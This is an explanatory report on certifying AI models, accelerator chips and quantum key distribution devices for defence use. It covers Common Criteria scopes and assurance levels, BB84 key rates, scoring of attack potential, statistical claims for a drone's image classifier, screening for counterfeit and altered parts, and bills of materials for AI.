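# Certifying AI and quantum components for defence: provenance, side channels, robustness and explainability

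## What certification means for AI and quantum components

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a laboratory has tested a product properly and that the product meets a stated set of requirements. Governments have certified smart cards, firewalls and encryption devices for decades, and armed forces rely on the results when they buy equipment whose inner workings they cannot inspect themselves. They now want similar evidence for two newer kinds of component: AI models with the chips that run them, and devices that exploit quantum physics, such as equipment that uses pulses of light to establish shared secret keys. No single scheme appears to cover both, so a buyer must combine evidence from security certification, safety assurance, supply-chain rules and military trials.

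### Evaluation, certification and accreditation

A supplier's own tests, even if thorough and honest, may not be enough for a buyer, because the supplier chose the test conditions and the attacks to try, and loses money if the product fails. Certification gives these decisions to someone else. Under the Common Criteria, the international framework for evaluating the security of IT products (published as ISO/IEC 15408), independent licensed laboratories test the product, a national scheme issues a certificate based on their results, and the other countries in the mutual recognition arrangement accept the certificate.

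The laboratory's part is *evaluation*, the testing and analysis of a product against stated requirements. It applies to one exact product, version and configuration, the *target of evaluation*. The requirements often come from a *protection profile*, a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. *Certification* is the authorised body's statement that the laboratory did this work properly and that the product met the requirements. Neither step gives anyone permission to use the product. That permission is *accreditation*, a decision by a responsible authority that a system may operate in a given setting with its remaining risks. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a senior official's decision to authorise operation and explicitly accept the risk. An official can turn down a certified product because the setting is too dangerous for it, or, where the rules leave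 room, accept a system with uncertified parts because the need is great. (Standards bodies also use "accreditation" for the approval of laboratories, which is a different matter.)

Announcements about quantum key distribution (QKD), which uses quantum states of light to agree on a secret key, show how easily these words are confused. In August 2026 the German firm Quantum Optics Jena said that its ELVIS system had withstood an independent laboratory's attacks. Quantum Computing Report (2026) says the tests covered six attack scenarios under ISO/IEC 23837, the international standard for evaluating QKD equipment, and found no major hardware weakness. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Optics Jena’s ELVIS System Passes Independent Security Testing for Quantum Communication* (2026) quotes the firm's chief executive acknowledging that quantum encryption is only as strong as its design and hardware.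 This was an evaluation, and the public account of it comes from the company. South Korea has gone further. DFN's *First QKD cryptographic system certified* (2025) reports that the country's National Intelligence Service certified the Clavis XG, a QKD product from the Swiss company IDQ, after tests of its software, protocols and optics. In Germany, the information security office, BSI, certified a protection profile for pairs of QKD modules on 18 January 2024, according to its *Common Criteria Protection Profile* (2024). That certificate covers a document of requirements and does not certify any device.

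Independent evaluators are harder to find for quantum devices than for smart cards. In 2024 the Quantum Communications Hub, a British research partnership, published *Technology assurance*, a commentary on the security principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *Technology assurance* calls for an independent institution with quantum expertise that would at least review the hardware tests. It rules out companies reviewing each other and advises against academics working as paid consultants, presumably because most people qualified to judge a QKD device either build such devices or take money from those who do.

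### The components

An AI model consists of a network structure and a large file of numbers, the weights, that determine its output. Its training data matter to a certifier as much as this file does, because someone who alters the data can change the model's behaviour without changing any code. The accelerator chip, a processor built to do many multiplications in parallel, holds the weights while it runs, so they can leak or be corrupted there.

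QKD modules send and receive the light from which two parties derive a key. Quantum random number generators measure a process whose outcome quantum theory treats as unpredictable, such as which way a photon leaves a half-silvered mirror. Quantum sensors use atoms or crystal defects to measure time, acceleration or magnetic fields, and they appeal to militaries partly because they could allow navigation without satellite signals. Quantum computers process information in quantum states and can in principle solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot. The main difficulty in certifying sensors and computers is establishing that they perform as their makers claim, whereas QKD modules and random number generators are bought for secrecy.

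Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) runs on ordinary chips and is designed to resist quantum computers, so it belongs in neither group despite its name. ML-KEM, a post-quantum algorithm that NIST has standardised for agreeing keys, consists of arithmetic on polynomials with whole-number coefficients, which a processor executes like any other program. Evaluators therefore test it as they would any cryptographic chip, checking whether it computes the right answer, whether its power use or timing reveals the key, and whether a deliberately induced fault disrupts it. All About Industries reports that the BSI certified Infineon's implementation of ML-KEM on an ordinary security controller under the Common Criteria at EAL6, near the top of the framework's assurance scale. Crypto4A (2026), a Canadian manufacturer, announced in August that its post-quantum module had passed Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a North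 American scheme for cryptographic modules that predates the post-quantum standards. Because PQC needs no quantum hardware, it can also go into existing equipment. The US Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* sets out plans to integrate commercial post-quantum products into the department's systems, including weapon platforms.

### Two invented examples

Suppose an army buys a small surveillance drone. A camera feeds pictures to an object-recognition model on an accelerator chip, and the model draws a box around each object and gives it a label such as truck, bus or armoured vehicle. A separate security chip checks the digital signatures on the software and the model file at start-up, and blocks the start if either has changed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all defence projects that include AI,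 lists object recognition in surveillance among its examples of the AI it covers.

Suppose two headquarters, 40 kilometres apart, share an optical fibre with a QKD module at each end. The modules produce keys, which ordinary encryption devices use to protect the traffic. If the quantum signal fails, the link falls back on PQC, as the Quantum Communications Hub recommends for such products.

Both cases are invented, and US forces could not field the QKD link today. Britta Hale, who directs post-quantum cryptography for the Pentagon's chief information officer, says in FedTech's *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping* (2026) that the department does not currently allow QKD for key distribution. The US National Security Agency also declines to support QKD for national security systems in its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, and considers PQC cheaper and easier to maintain. The example therefore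 assumes that the two headquarters belong to a country whose authorities permit QKD.

### How an image classifier gets its behaviour

The part of the drone's model that names the object inside a box takes a grid of pixel values as input. The network multiplies these by its weights and adds them up, layer after layer, to produce one number per class. A final step turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to one. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Training corrects the weights with labelled pictures. For each picture, the training program computes a loss, commonly L = −ln(p), where p is the model's score for the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves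 each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the scores are mostly right, though nobody has written down what a truck looks like. The model uses whatever patterns separated the labelled pictures, which may include the road under the truck. For this reason, the UK Ministry of Defence requires three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for the developers to judge when it has trained enough, and one for a separate team to verify the result. An enemy can also use the gradient. By holding the weights fixed and computing the gradient for the pixels instead, an attacker can learn which small changes to a picture raise the loss most and construct an *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose to make a model err.

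### How a QKD link produces a key

In a prepare-and-measure link, one module prepares states of light and the other measures them. In BB84, the best-known protocol, the sender randomly picks a bit for each pulse and one of two ways to encode it, for instance upright polarisation (horizontal for 0, vertical for 1) or diagonal. The receiver picks one of the same two settings at random and measures, getting the sender's bit if the settings match and a random bit otherwise. The modules then announce their settings, but not the bits, over an ordinary channel and discard the mismatches, which leaves about half of the detected pulses. An eavesdropper who measures each pulse and sends on a replacement has to guess the setting. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess gives the receiver a wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the remaining bits disagree. The modules estimate the error rate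 Q from a sample, correct the errors, and compress the remaining bits into a shorter key about which an eavesdropper knows practically nothing. With ideal devices and very long keys, the fraction of bits that survives correction and compression is 1 − 2h(Q), where h(Q) = −Q·log₂(Q) − (1−Q)·log₂(1−Q). This fraction is about 72% at an error rate of 2% and falls to zero at about 11%, where the modules cannot produce a key.

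QKD modules treat every error as the work of an eavesdropper, even when a warm detector caused it, and shorten the key to match, so the method does not depend on identifying an actual eavesdropper. The ordinary channel must be authenticated, because an attacker who could impersonate each module to the other could agree a separate key with each. The Quantum Communications Hub expects QKD products to use post-quantum cryptography (PQC) for this authentication, so the security of the quantum link depends partly on conventional cryptography.

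### Why older certification fits them badly

In conventional software assurance, as the UK Ministry of Defence describes it, an assessor can trace requirements from the whole system to what the software must do, how it will do it, and then the code and its tests, and can also trace them back. In machine learning, this chain often breaks at the step that specifies how the software will meet a requirement. For example, no weight in the drone's model corresponds to the requirement to tell a bus from a troop carrier. Where a behaviour comes from training, the ministry instead requires a demonstration that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

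The data thus partly replace a specification, and the evidence becomes statistical. If the model makes no mistake on 3,000 independent test pictures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, but only for pictures of the kind tested. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a risk guide from a working group on military AI, lists familiar ways that pictures can come to differ from those tested: a different climate, night instead of day, or a sensor mounted in another position. It also warns that test data gathered in the same way as the training data can make a model look more accurate than it is.

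The British directive calls the remaining doubt "assurance risk" and forbids the use of AI where that risk is too great. It does not rule out AI in general. Some systems can tolerate some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and the established methods still apply to the rest of the software. An evaluator can assess the drone's security chip much as evaluators assessed its predecessors.

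QKD has almost the opposite problem. Its specification, a mathematical proof that the key is secret, is unusually exact, but the proof concerns idealised devices. The simplest proofs for BB84 assume that each pulse holds exactly one photon. *Towards Global Quantum Key Distribution* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that practical systems mostly use weak laser pulses instead, because these sources are robust and efficient. The number of photons in a laser pulse varies at random. With an average of 0.1 photons per pulse, about one in twenty non-empty pulses contains two or more photons, and an eavesdropper could keep a spare one without causing an error. Designers have addressed this problem with better protocols and proofs. Detectors also depart from the ideal. By the same review's figures, a typical semiconductor detector for near-infrared light registers about 30% of the photons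 that reach it and fires tens of thousands of times a second when none has arrived.

An evaluator of the link between the headquarters therefore has to find every point at which the equipment departs from the proof and ask what an attacker could do with it. The Quantum Communications Hub wants developers to identify these discrepancies and keep a catalogue of known attacks and countermeasures. It leaves the search for new attacks to universities and specialist laboratories, because the cost might ruin a manufacturer. That is reasonable, but a certificate can then cover only the discrepancies that somebody has already noticed.

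The NSA argues that cryptography tolerates far less error than most physical engineering, which makes QKD very difficult to validate, and notes that researchers have attacked commercial systems through their hardware. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agency has since added that the security of certified QKD equipment can weaken in the field. These are good reasons to distrust claims that the laws of physics alone protect a product. They are weaker arguments against certification, since smart cards also leak through their hardware and evaluators have learned to certify them. Evaluators do not yet have comparable experience with QKD. The team that drafted the German profile worked on it for about two years, mostly to reconcile manufacturers, security authorities and network operators, and Deutsche Telekom's *With patience to the industry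 standard* describes the result as the first protection profile for QKD anywhere. It covers only prepare-and-measure modules, which excludes systems such as ELVIS that distribute entangled pairs of photons.

The QKD evaluator can still compare the device with an ideal, but the drone's evaluator has no complete description of correct behaviour for the model. That evaluator has to build the case from data, tests and whatever can be learned about how the model reaches its outputs.

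### The four properties

*Provenance* is the documented, checkable origin and history of a part, model or dataset, such as a record of who collected the drone's training pictures and who could have altered them. *Leakage* is the escape of secret information, such as a cryptographic key or a model's weights, through a side channel, which is an unintended physical or timing signal. *Robustness* is the ability to keep working as claimed when conditions change or an enemy interferes, for example by painting a pattern on a truck roof or shining a bright light into a QKD receiver. *Explainability* is the degree to which the people responsible can find out why a component produced a given output. It matters much more for the drone's model than for the QKD modules, because engineers can largely derive the modules' behaviour from a written design and known physics.

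## Stating what is claimed: scope, threats and level of assurance

Before a laboratory can test whether a QKD link is secure or a drone's model is robust, someone must write down which equipment the claim covers, what it must protect and how capable an attacker it must withstand. Under the Common Criteria, the supplier does this in a *security target*, a document specific to one product. The evaluator starts examining this document before testing anything. A certificate covers only the claims in the security target, so good testing cannot make up for a careless or evasive claim.

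### From boundary to assurance level

A security target first defines the boundary of the target of evaluation. Everything outside that boundary belongs to the operational environment. The security target may state assumptions about this environment, which the evaluator takes as true. It then lists the assets and the threats to them, and specifies which threats the product must counter itself and which the site and its staff will handle. *Security functional requirements*, mostly taken from a standard catalogue, set out what the product must do to counter its share of the threats. One of them, for example, requires a product to destroy cryptographic keys by a stated method. *Security assurance requirements* set out the evidence that the developer must supply and the checks that the evaluator must make. Where a protection profile exists, it already contains much of this material, and the supplier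 completes the rest.

The assurance requirements come in seven standard packages, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each includes a grade of vulnerability analysis, coded AVA_VAN, in which the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them.

| Level | Official description | Vulnerability analysis | Attack potential resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
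| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

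A semiformal design description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, and a formal one uses mathematics with explicit rules of inference. The vulnerability analysis also becomes more thorough at higher grades. Under the current Common Criteria methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators at the two lowest grades need to know only the flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they also search conference papers and university theses. For AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they also plan the analysis in advance and work through all the design evidence.

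A higher level therefore gives a buyer more reason to believe the claim, but it does not mean that the claim covers more. A supplier can reach EAL6 with a narrow boundary and a short list of functions, while a product that does far more may reach only EAL2. No level establishes that a cryptographic algorithm is sound, because the methodology excludes weaknesses in the algorithm from vulnerability analysis.

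### The QKD profile as a written claim

The QKD profile that BSI certified in January 2024 is an example of a careful claim. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, publishes it as GS QKD 016, and its certificate number is BSI-CC-PP-0120-2024. *Quantum Key Distribution (QKD); Common Criteria Protection Profile* (Gramegna and Degiovanni, 2023) sets out the first edition, which predates the certificate and follows the previous version of the Common Criteria. The certified edition follows the current version, CC:2022, and BSI (2024) describes it as having the same boundary, intended site and assurance level.

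The target of evaluation is a pair of modules with their user guidance. The fibre between them is outside the boundary because it may cross unguarded ground and the modules must still produce secret keys. The assets are the keys and the key distribution service. The modules must protect the keys' secrecy and integrity and prevent unauthorised use of the service. The profile does not require availability, so cutting the fibre, or disturbing the light until the error rate is too high for a key, violates none of its requirements. An army that needs the link to keep running must state that requirement elsewhere.

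The profile lists six threats. A legitimate user may obtain keys or services meant for someone else, and an intruder may take over a session another user has left open. An attacker may listen to the traffic on the fibre or manipulate it, for instance to bias the key towards certain bit patterns. An attacker may also exploit a malfunction, including one caused by bad calibration, or may discover a module's internal state by measuring its emissions, sending probe signals into it or X-raying it.

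The profile's threat model includes organised crime and foreign intelligence services, so it combines EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 instead of the AVA_VAN.3 that EAL4 normally contains. Gramegna and Degiovanni explain that EAL4 is the smallest package that satisfies all the dependencies of AVA_VAN.5. The profile also adds ALC_DVS.2, a stricter requirement for security at development and production sites, because such attackers might tamper with the modules before delivery. Suppliers often shorten such combinations to "EAL4+", which doesn't show whether a product resists attackers with enhanced-basic or high attack potential.

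The profile relies on the site for much of the protection. It assumes that administrators and maintainers are trustworthy and that only authorised staff can reach the modules. Ordinary commercial warehouse protection is not enough. The site must also prevent anyone outside it from picking up electromagnetic, acoustic or power signals from the modules, so the basic profile requires evaluators to examine only leakage through the fibre. If staff cannot rule out that an intruder has reached a module, they must take it out of service and treat as compromised every key generated since they could last rule this out.

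Buyers whose sites differ can ask for optional packages. One covers physical self-protection for modules in commercial premises, and another covers secure connections to users outside the protected room. A third lets the owner load the initial authentication key after delivery. Without that package, the manufacturer installs the key, and if the two modules fall out of sync on which authentication key to use next, the owner has to retire both modules permanently.

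The claim also sets an upper limit, ε, on the probability that a single run delivers a key that is not secret, not random or not identical at both ends. Over N runs, the probability of at least one bad key is then at most N·ε. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰ and the modules completed one run per second, this bound would reach about 0.3% after a year. The modules must therefore count their attempts, with a counter that nobody can reset, and either show the count to authorised users or stop at a set limit. The profile leaves the value of ε to be set in each product's security target, so two conforming products can make claims of very different strength.

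The value of ε comes from the security proof, which the laboratory does not evaluate. The certification body approves the proof and may consider the opinion of a reputable group. The evaluators then check whether the proof suits the product and whether the hardware meets the proof's assumptions. They also look for imperfections that could affect the keys, but the profile does not require them to calculate how much these raise ε. A buyer should therefore treat ε as a property of the protocol and look to the vulnerability analysis for evidence about the actual device.

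### Scoring an attack on the link

Suppose an evaluator of the link between the two headquarters taps the fibre, shines laser light into the sending module and measures the faint reflection. The reflection contains some information about the setting the module chose for each pulse, so an attacker might learn the key without causing errors. ISO/IEC 23837 covers how to test for such attacks. If this one works in the laboratory despite the module's filters, the product's certificate depends on the attack potential, which the evaluator calculates by adding points for five factors.

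The judgements in this table are invented, while the points come from the Common Criteria methodology.

| Factor | Evaluator's judgement | Points | Next category up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two months | 7 | Up to three months: 10 |
| Expertise | An expert in optics | 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 | Documents limited to specified teams: 7 |
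| Window of opportunity | Access for less than a month | 4 | Access for a month or more: 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised, but available to buy | 4 | Purpose-built or restricted: 7 |
| **Total** | | **24** | |

An attack with a total score of 20 to 24 requires high attack potential. AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers with that potential, so every successful attack must score at least 25, and the module fails by one point. It would pass AVA_VAN.4, where the minimum is 20.

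Moving any one of the five factors up a category would turn the failure into a pass. The equipment score can depend on a fine judgement. The methodology rates equipment as purpose-built if distinct steps of an attack need clearly different benches of specialised equipment. The module fails with 24 points if an evaluator counts the laser that sends light in and the detector that reads the reflection as one bench, which scores 4, but passes with 27 if the evaluator counts them as two, which scores 7. Evaluators may also choose intermediate values when a factor falls near the edge of a category, and even the smallest such adjustment would be enough for a pass.

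The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting to the technology. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has its own scoring for one type of hardware and treats the number of samples an attacker needs separately from the window of opportunity. The evaluator also has to consider whether an attacker could substitute one resource for another, such as a skilled team for two months of work, and should use the route with the lower score. The table makes evaluators record their judgements in a form that others can challenge, but a total close to 25 is weak evidence of whether a real intelligence service could carry out the attack. A buyer with much to lose should ask how close the best known attack came.

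Conditions at the site can also exclude an attack from the calculation. If an attacker would need two weeks beside a module and regular patrols would discover the intrusion sooner, the evaluator rates the window of opportunity as "none" and excludes the attack, however cheap its equipment. The evaluator cannot use this argument for the tapped fibre, because the profile assumes that nobody protects it.

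### A parallel claim for the drone

The drone's model needs a claim of the same precision. An invented one might read:

> The model labels trucks, buses and armoured vehicles that are at least 40 pixels long in images taken from 100 to 300 metres above ground, in daylight, without snow and with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. With 95% confidence, it labels fewer than one bus in 1,000 as an armoured vehicle and finds at least nine in ten armoured vehicles. When an opponent has painted or covered the vehicles, it labels fewer than one bus in 100 as an armoured vehicle, again with 95% confidence. The opponent may know the type of network but has no access to its weights, its training data or the drone.

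The first sentence gives the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system is claimed to work. The others state the error rates, the confidence the test must support and the permitted attacker. Both error rates are necessary, because a model that never reported an armoured vehicle would never mistake a bus for one, but it would miss every armoured vehicle.

It also matters whether the error rate is per picture or per vehicle. A bus in view for 20 seconds appears in 500 pictures if the camera takes 25 a second. If the model mislabels one picture in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the probability that it mislabels that bus at least once is about 39%. Errors in successive pictures are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, which is a good reason to state and test the claim per vehicle.

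The Common Criteria can easily express the protection around the model. A security target could require the security chip to reject an altered model file, restrict updates to authorised staff, keep the weights from being read and record failures. The QKD profile already contains comparable requirements for access control, self-tests and audit records.

The error rates are harder than ε, although both are probabilities, because the existing methodology does not settle how to collect representative pictures for the drone or how many to use. The standard catalogue also lacks a requirement for object recognition, but somebody could write one, as the QKD profile did for quantum key distribution. Part 4 of the Common Criteria provides a framework for specifying new evaluation methods, but StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 15408-4:2022 Part 4*, a catalogue entry for the standard, makes clear that it leaves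 the methods to whoever proposes them. Under the existing methodology's sampling rules, evaluators choose evidence deliberately, not at random. That is sensible for checking a developer's documents and repeating a few of its tests, but a 95% confidence bound normally depends on random sampling from the conditions in the claim.

Vulnerability analysis fits the attacker clause badly, because under AVA_VAN.5 one successful attack that scores below 25 means failure, but the drone's claim tolerates some successes. If an opponent disguises 1,000 buses and the model mistakes five of them for armoured vehicles, the observed rate is within the limit. If a single mislabelled bus counted as a security failure, almost any image classifier would fail. It seems more practical to split the claim into a security target for the chip and the model file, and a statistical claim for the labels.

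It would be safer to write the operational design domain as functions the component must perform than as assumptions about its environment. If the drone were assumed to fly only in daylight, the evaluator would not have to test it at dusk, and the commander would have to enforce the limit. That is harder than keeping a room locked, because night may fall during a mission. If the drone were instead required to measure the light level and withhold its labels when the picture is too dark, the evaluator could test that function. The QKD modules follow the same principle when they monitor conditions on the fibre and stop issuing keys outside safe limits.

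### When the deployment does not match the certificate

Suppose the army buys QKD modules with a valid certificate under the basic profile and installs them in a guarded room at each headquarters. The encryption devices that use the keys are in an equipment room down the corridor, so an unprotected cable carries the keys out of the secure area. The certificate is still valid, but it does not cover this setup, because the basic profile assumes that everyone and everything receiving a key is inside the same secure area, and it does not protect keys after export. Gramegna and Degiovanni call keeping everything in one secure area very inconvenient for installations of any scale, which suggests that many buyers will be tempted not to do it. The army should have specified the package for secure connections or moved the encryption devices into the guarded room.

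A later change can have the same effect. If one headquarters moves to a rented office, the profile's assumption that both modules are at equally secure sites no longer holds, and attacks that the evaluator dismissed because of guards and patrols become possible. If the army extends the link with a relay station, uncertified equipment there may handle the keys between two certified pairs of modules. ETSI has planned a separate protection profile for key processing modules, which shows that the existing one does not cover every part of a QKD network.

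The drone's supplier might advertise "EAL6 security" because its security chip has a certificate at that level, but the certificate covers only the chip. If the supplier leaves open a maintenance port through which a technician can start the drone without the signature check, an attacker can load a different model without defeating the chip. The Common Criteria methodology covers such cases when evaluators assess several certified components as one product. They must check again whether the reasons for dismissing each known weakness still hold, for example whether a service that an earlier evaluator assumed was switched off is now running. They also consider whether two weaknesses that are harmless separately become exploitable together. But this happens only if somebody commissions an evaluation of the combined product, and a buyer who sees a certificate for the most sensitive part may conclude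 that there is no need.

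## Tracing where chips, optics, models and data came from

If a supplier builds a drone with memory chips from an unknown dealer after the evaluation, or retrains the drone's model on altered pictures, the army receives a system that nobody has evaluated. Provenance records should show that the delivered parts, weights and data match those evaluated, and who could have interfered with them beforehand.

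### Counterfeit, recycled and altered parts

A counterfeit chip does not match its markings. It may be a copy, a cheap part relabelled as a better one, or a reject taken from the factory's waste. A recycled chip is a genuine part that a dealer has removed from a scrapped circuit board, cleaned and sold as new. It often works when tested but fails early. People sell both kinds for profit, so they sell many of them. A maliciously altered chip is made to produce a particular effect, such as making a security chip accept an unsigned model file after a secret command. It may come from the authorised factory with genuine markings and pass every test in its datasheet.

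Inspectors start with the supplier's records. They trace invoices and certificates back to the original manufacturer and check the part's lot number and date code against the manufacturer's. A gap in the chain is a reason to test more, though it does not prove fraud. Inspectors also need a *hardware bill of materials*, a structured list of the product's physical parts and their makers. For the drone, this list should include the accelerator, memory and security chip as well as the circuit boards, because a board maker may change memory suppliers between batches without changing the board's part number.

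The next checks leave the part intact. Under a microscope, sanding marks or a fresh black coating suggest that somebody has replaced the original markings. X-ray images show the size of the silicon die and the wires around it, which inspectors compare with those of a known genuine part. Electrical tests measure speed, current and voltage across the rated temperature range. A relabelled cheap part may fail in the cold, and a used one may run slower than a new one. For a few parts, inspectors also dissolve the package with acid to examine the die, which destroys the part.

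Unlike these checks, a *physical unclonable function* identifies an individual chip, using small manufacturing variations that the factory cannot control. In one common type, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Suppose the manufacturer records the start-up values of 1,000 cells and the army reads them again on delivery. If noise flips 5% of the cells, the right chip differs from its record in about 50 places, while any other chip differs in about 500, so a limit of 250 easily separates the two. A match shows that the army has the chip the manufacturer recorded, but it does not reveal whether somebody altered the design before the recording.

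### What a clean sample proves

Inspectors can apply slow or destructive tests only to a sample. If a fraction p of a large lot is bad, the probability that n randomly chosen parts are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% once n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. An inspector who tests 299 parts and finds nothing wrong can therefore be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the lot are bad.

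This result assumes a random sample and a test that catches every bad part. If the test misses half of them, the inspector needs 598 clean parts. The inspector also has to test a larger share of a small lot. If two parts in a lot of 200 are bad (1%), the inspector has to test 155 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling works reasonably well against counterfeiters, because a dealer who slips in one fake per thousand earns little. But an intelligence service may need only one altered chip. If that chip is in a lot of 10,000, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including it. An inspector would have to test 9,500 chips to raise that chance to 95%, and destructive tests would leave the army with only 500. The test would also have to reveal the alteration, which might be a few extra transistors among billions. An attacker could also avoid the sampling altogether by swapping in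 the altered chip after the inspection, while the lot is on its way to the customer.

Defending against a targeted implant therefore largely means making the target hard to find and reach. NATO's (2017) supply-chain requirements for vendors of security products include several such measures. Vendors should divide duties in the factory so that fewer people can tamper with a product, and track scrap until it is destroyed. They should also ship equipment in tamper-evident packaging, with bar codes or similar labels that do not openly identify the customer, so that it is harder for a warehouse worker to pick out the box going to a headquarters.

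A NATO vendor's main evidence is a statement about its own security. It must also ask its direct suppliers for an assessment of their security and share the results with the contracting authority. NATO recommends regular checks by independent third parties and the life-cycle requirements of the Common Criteria, which include ALC_DVS.2 from the QKD profile. A buyer can trust a vendor more if it has followed both recommendations, because someone other than the vendor has then looked at the factory.

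### Why optical parts need individual measurements

Only a few firms make single-photon detectors, suitable lasers and high-quality optical isolators, so a QKD manufacturer that distrusts one supplier may have few alternatives. Good records of origin are also less useful for these parts than for memory chips, which should store data equally well if they are of the same type. Isolators of the same type can give a QKD module different levels of protection.

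An isolator lets light out of the sending module and blocks most of the light that an attacker shines in from the fibre. With 50 decibels of isolation, one part in 100,000 of the incoming light gets through, and with 30 decibels, one part in 1,000 does. Isolation varies with wavelength and temperature, and an isolator made for one telecommunications wavelength may block far less light at another, which an attacker could use instead. An attacker may also be able to exploit a difference in timing or sensitivity between two detectors, even if each meets its specification.

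The provenance record for a QKD module should therefore link the serial number of each important optical part to measurements of that part across the wavelengths and temperatures that matter for security. Measuring only a sample of parts is a poor substitute, because an army that buys 20 links receives only 40 modules, and one weak isolator can expose the keys of a whole link. The measurements can also help identify the parts later. If a technician measures an isolator again during maintenance and the results have changed, the part has aged, suffered damage or been swapped, and the module should not go back into service until somebody knows which.

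### US rules on counterfeit parts and Chinese chips

US defence rules leave much of the work of keeping out counterfeits to contractors. The DFARS clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), part of the Pentagon's procurement regulations, applies only to contractors subject to the federal Cost Accounting Standards, and contracting officers leave it out of contracts reserved for small businesses. A second clause, on the sources of electronic parts, applies more widely. The DFARS instructions require officers to use it when they buy electronic parts, equipment that contains them or services that supply them, even if the product is an ordinary commercial one. A contractor that cannot verify a part's source must notify the contracting officer in writing and is responsible for inspecting, testing and authenticating the part, according to the National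 Law Review (2026). A small drone maker may therefore have no duty to run a full detection system but still have to account for where its chips came from.

A separate US law will exclude some chips because of who made them, even if they are genuine and work properly. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products or services that include semiconductors from three Chinese companies, with limited exceptions. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) names them as SMIC, a contract chipmaker, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, and other firms that the US government finds to be owned by, controlled by or connected to the government of a country of concern. It takes effect on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition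 on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule published in February 2026, would implement part of the ban and was open for comments until 20 April.

To comply, a drone maker needs to know who made the memory on a circuit board it bought fully assembled from another firm. If a banned company made the memory, the drone maker may have to redesign the product, the law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. The redesigned drone would then differ from the one the laboratory tested.

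### Bills of materials for AI

Software already has an equivalent of the hardware list. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, sets out what such a list should contain. Compared with the 2021 version, it adds a hash of each component and a digital signature from whoever compiled the list. A *hash* is a short string that a standard algorithm calculates from a file. Changing one pixel or one weight gives a completely different hash, and with a good algorithm nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The guidance also applies to AI software, but leaves any extra items that AI needs to other documents. It refers to Indian guidelines that extend these lists to hardware, cryptography, AI and quantum technology.

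The extra items for AI come from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published a first outline in June 2025 and a detailed list in May 2026. The list's seven groups of entries cover the bill of materials itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entries for a model include its producer, its version, the hash of its weights and its lineage, meaning any earlier model it derives from. The entries for a dataset include its hash, its origin, and the methods used to collect and label the data and to generate any synthetic data. The infrastructure entries can link to a hardware bill of materials, so a single set of records could cover the drone's model and the accelerator it runs on.

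The G7 list is voluntary. If the person compiling it has no access to the model file, the hash entry should say the value is unknown, so that a buyer can see the gap. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that the list is not enough by itself and must be used with tools such as vulnerability scanners. This suits ordinary software, where a scanner can match a component to a public list of known flaws, but there may be no such list for a custom model that only one army uses.

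### From training pictures to the drone

For the drone, a complete set of records might look like this.

| Stage | Contents of the record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, place and date of each picture, with its hash | The team that gathered the pictures |
| Labelling | The labels, who assigned them and with which tools | The labelling contractor |
| Final dataset | One hash covering all pictures and labels | The supplier's data manager |
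| Training | Hashes of the dataset, the code, any pre-trained starting model and the resulting weights, plus the settings | The training server |
| Conversion | Hashes of the weights before and after conversion for the accelerator | The build server |
| Evaluation | Hash of the converted file that the laboratory tested | The laboratory |
| Release | Hash and version number of the file for the drones | The supplier |

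Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so an investigator can start with the file on a drone and work back to individual pictures. The conversion stage is easy to overlook. To save memory and power, an accelerator often stores weights with fewer digits than the training program used, which slightly changes the model's output. If the laboratory tests the weights from before conversion, its results are for a different file from the one on the drone.

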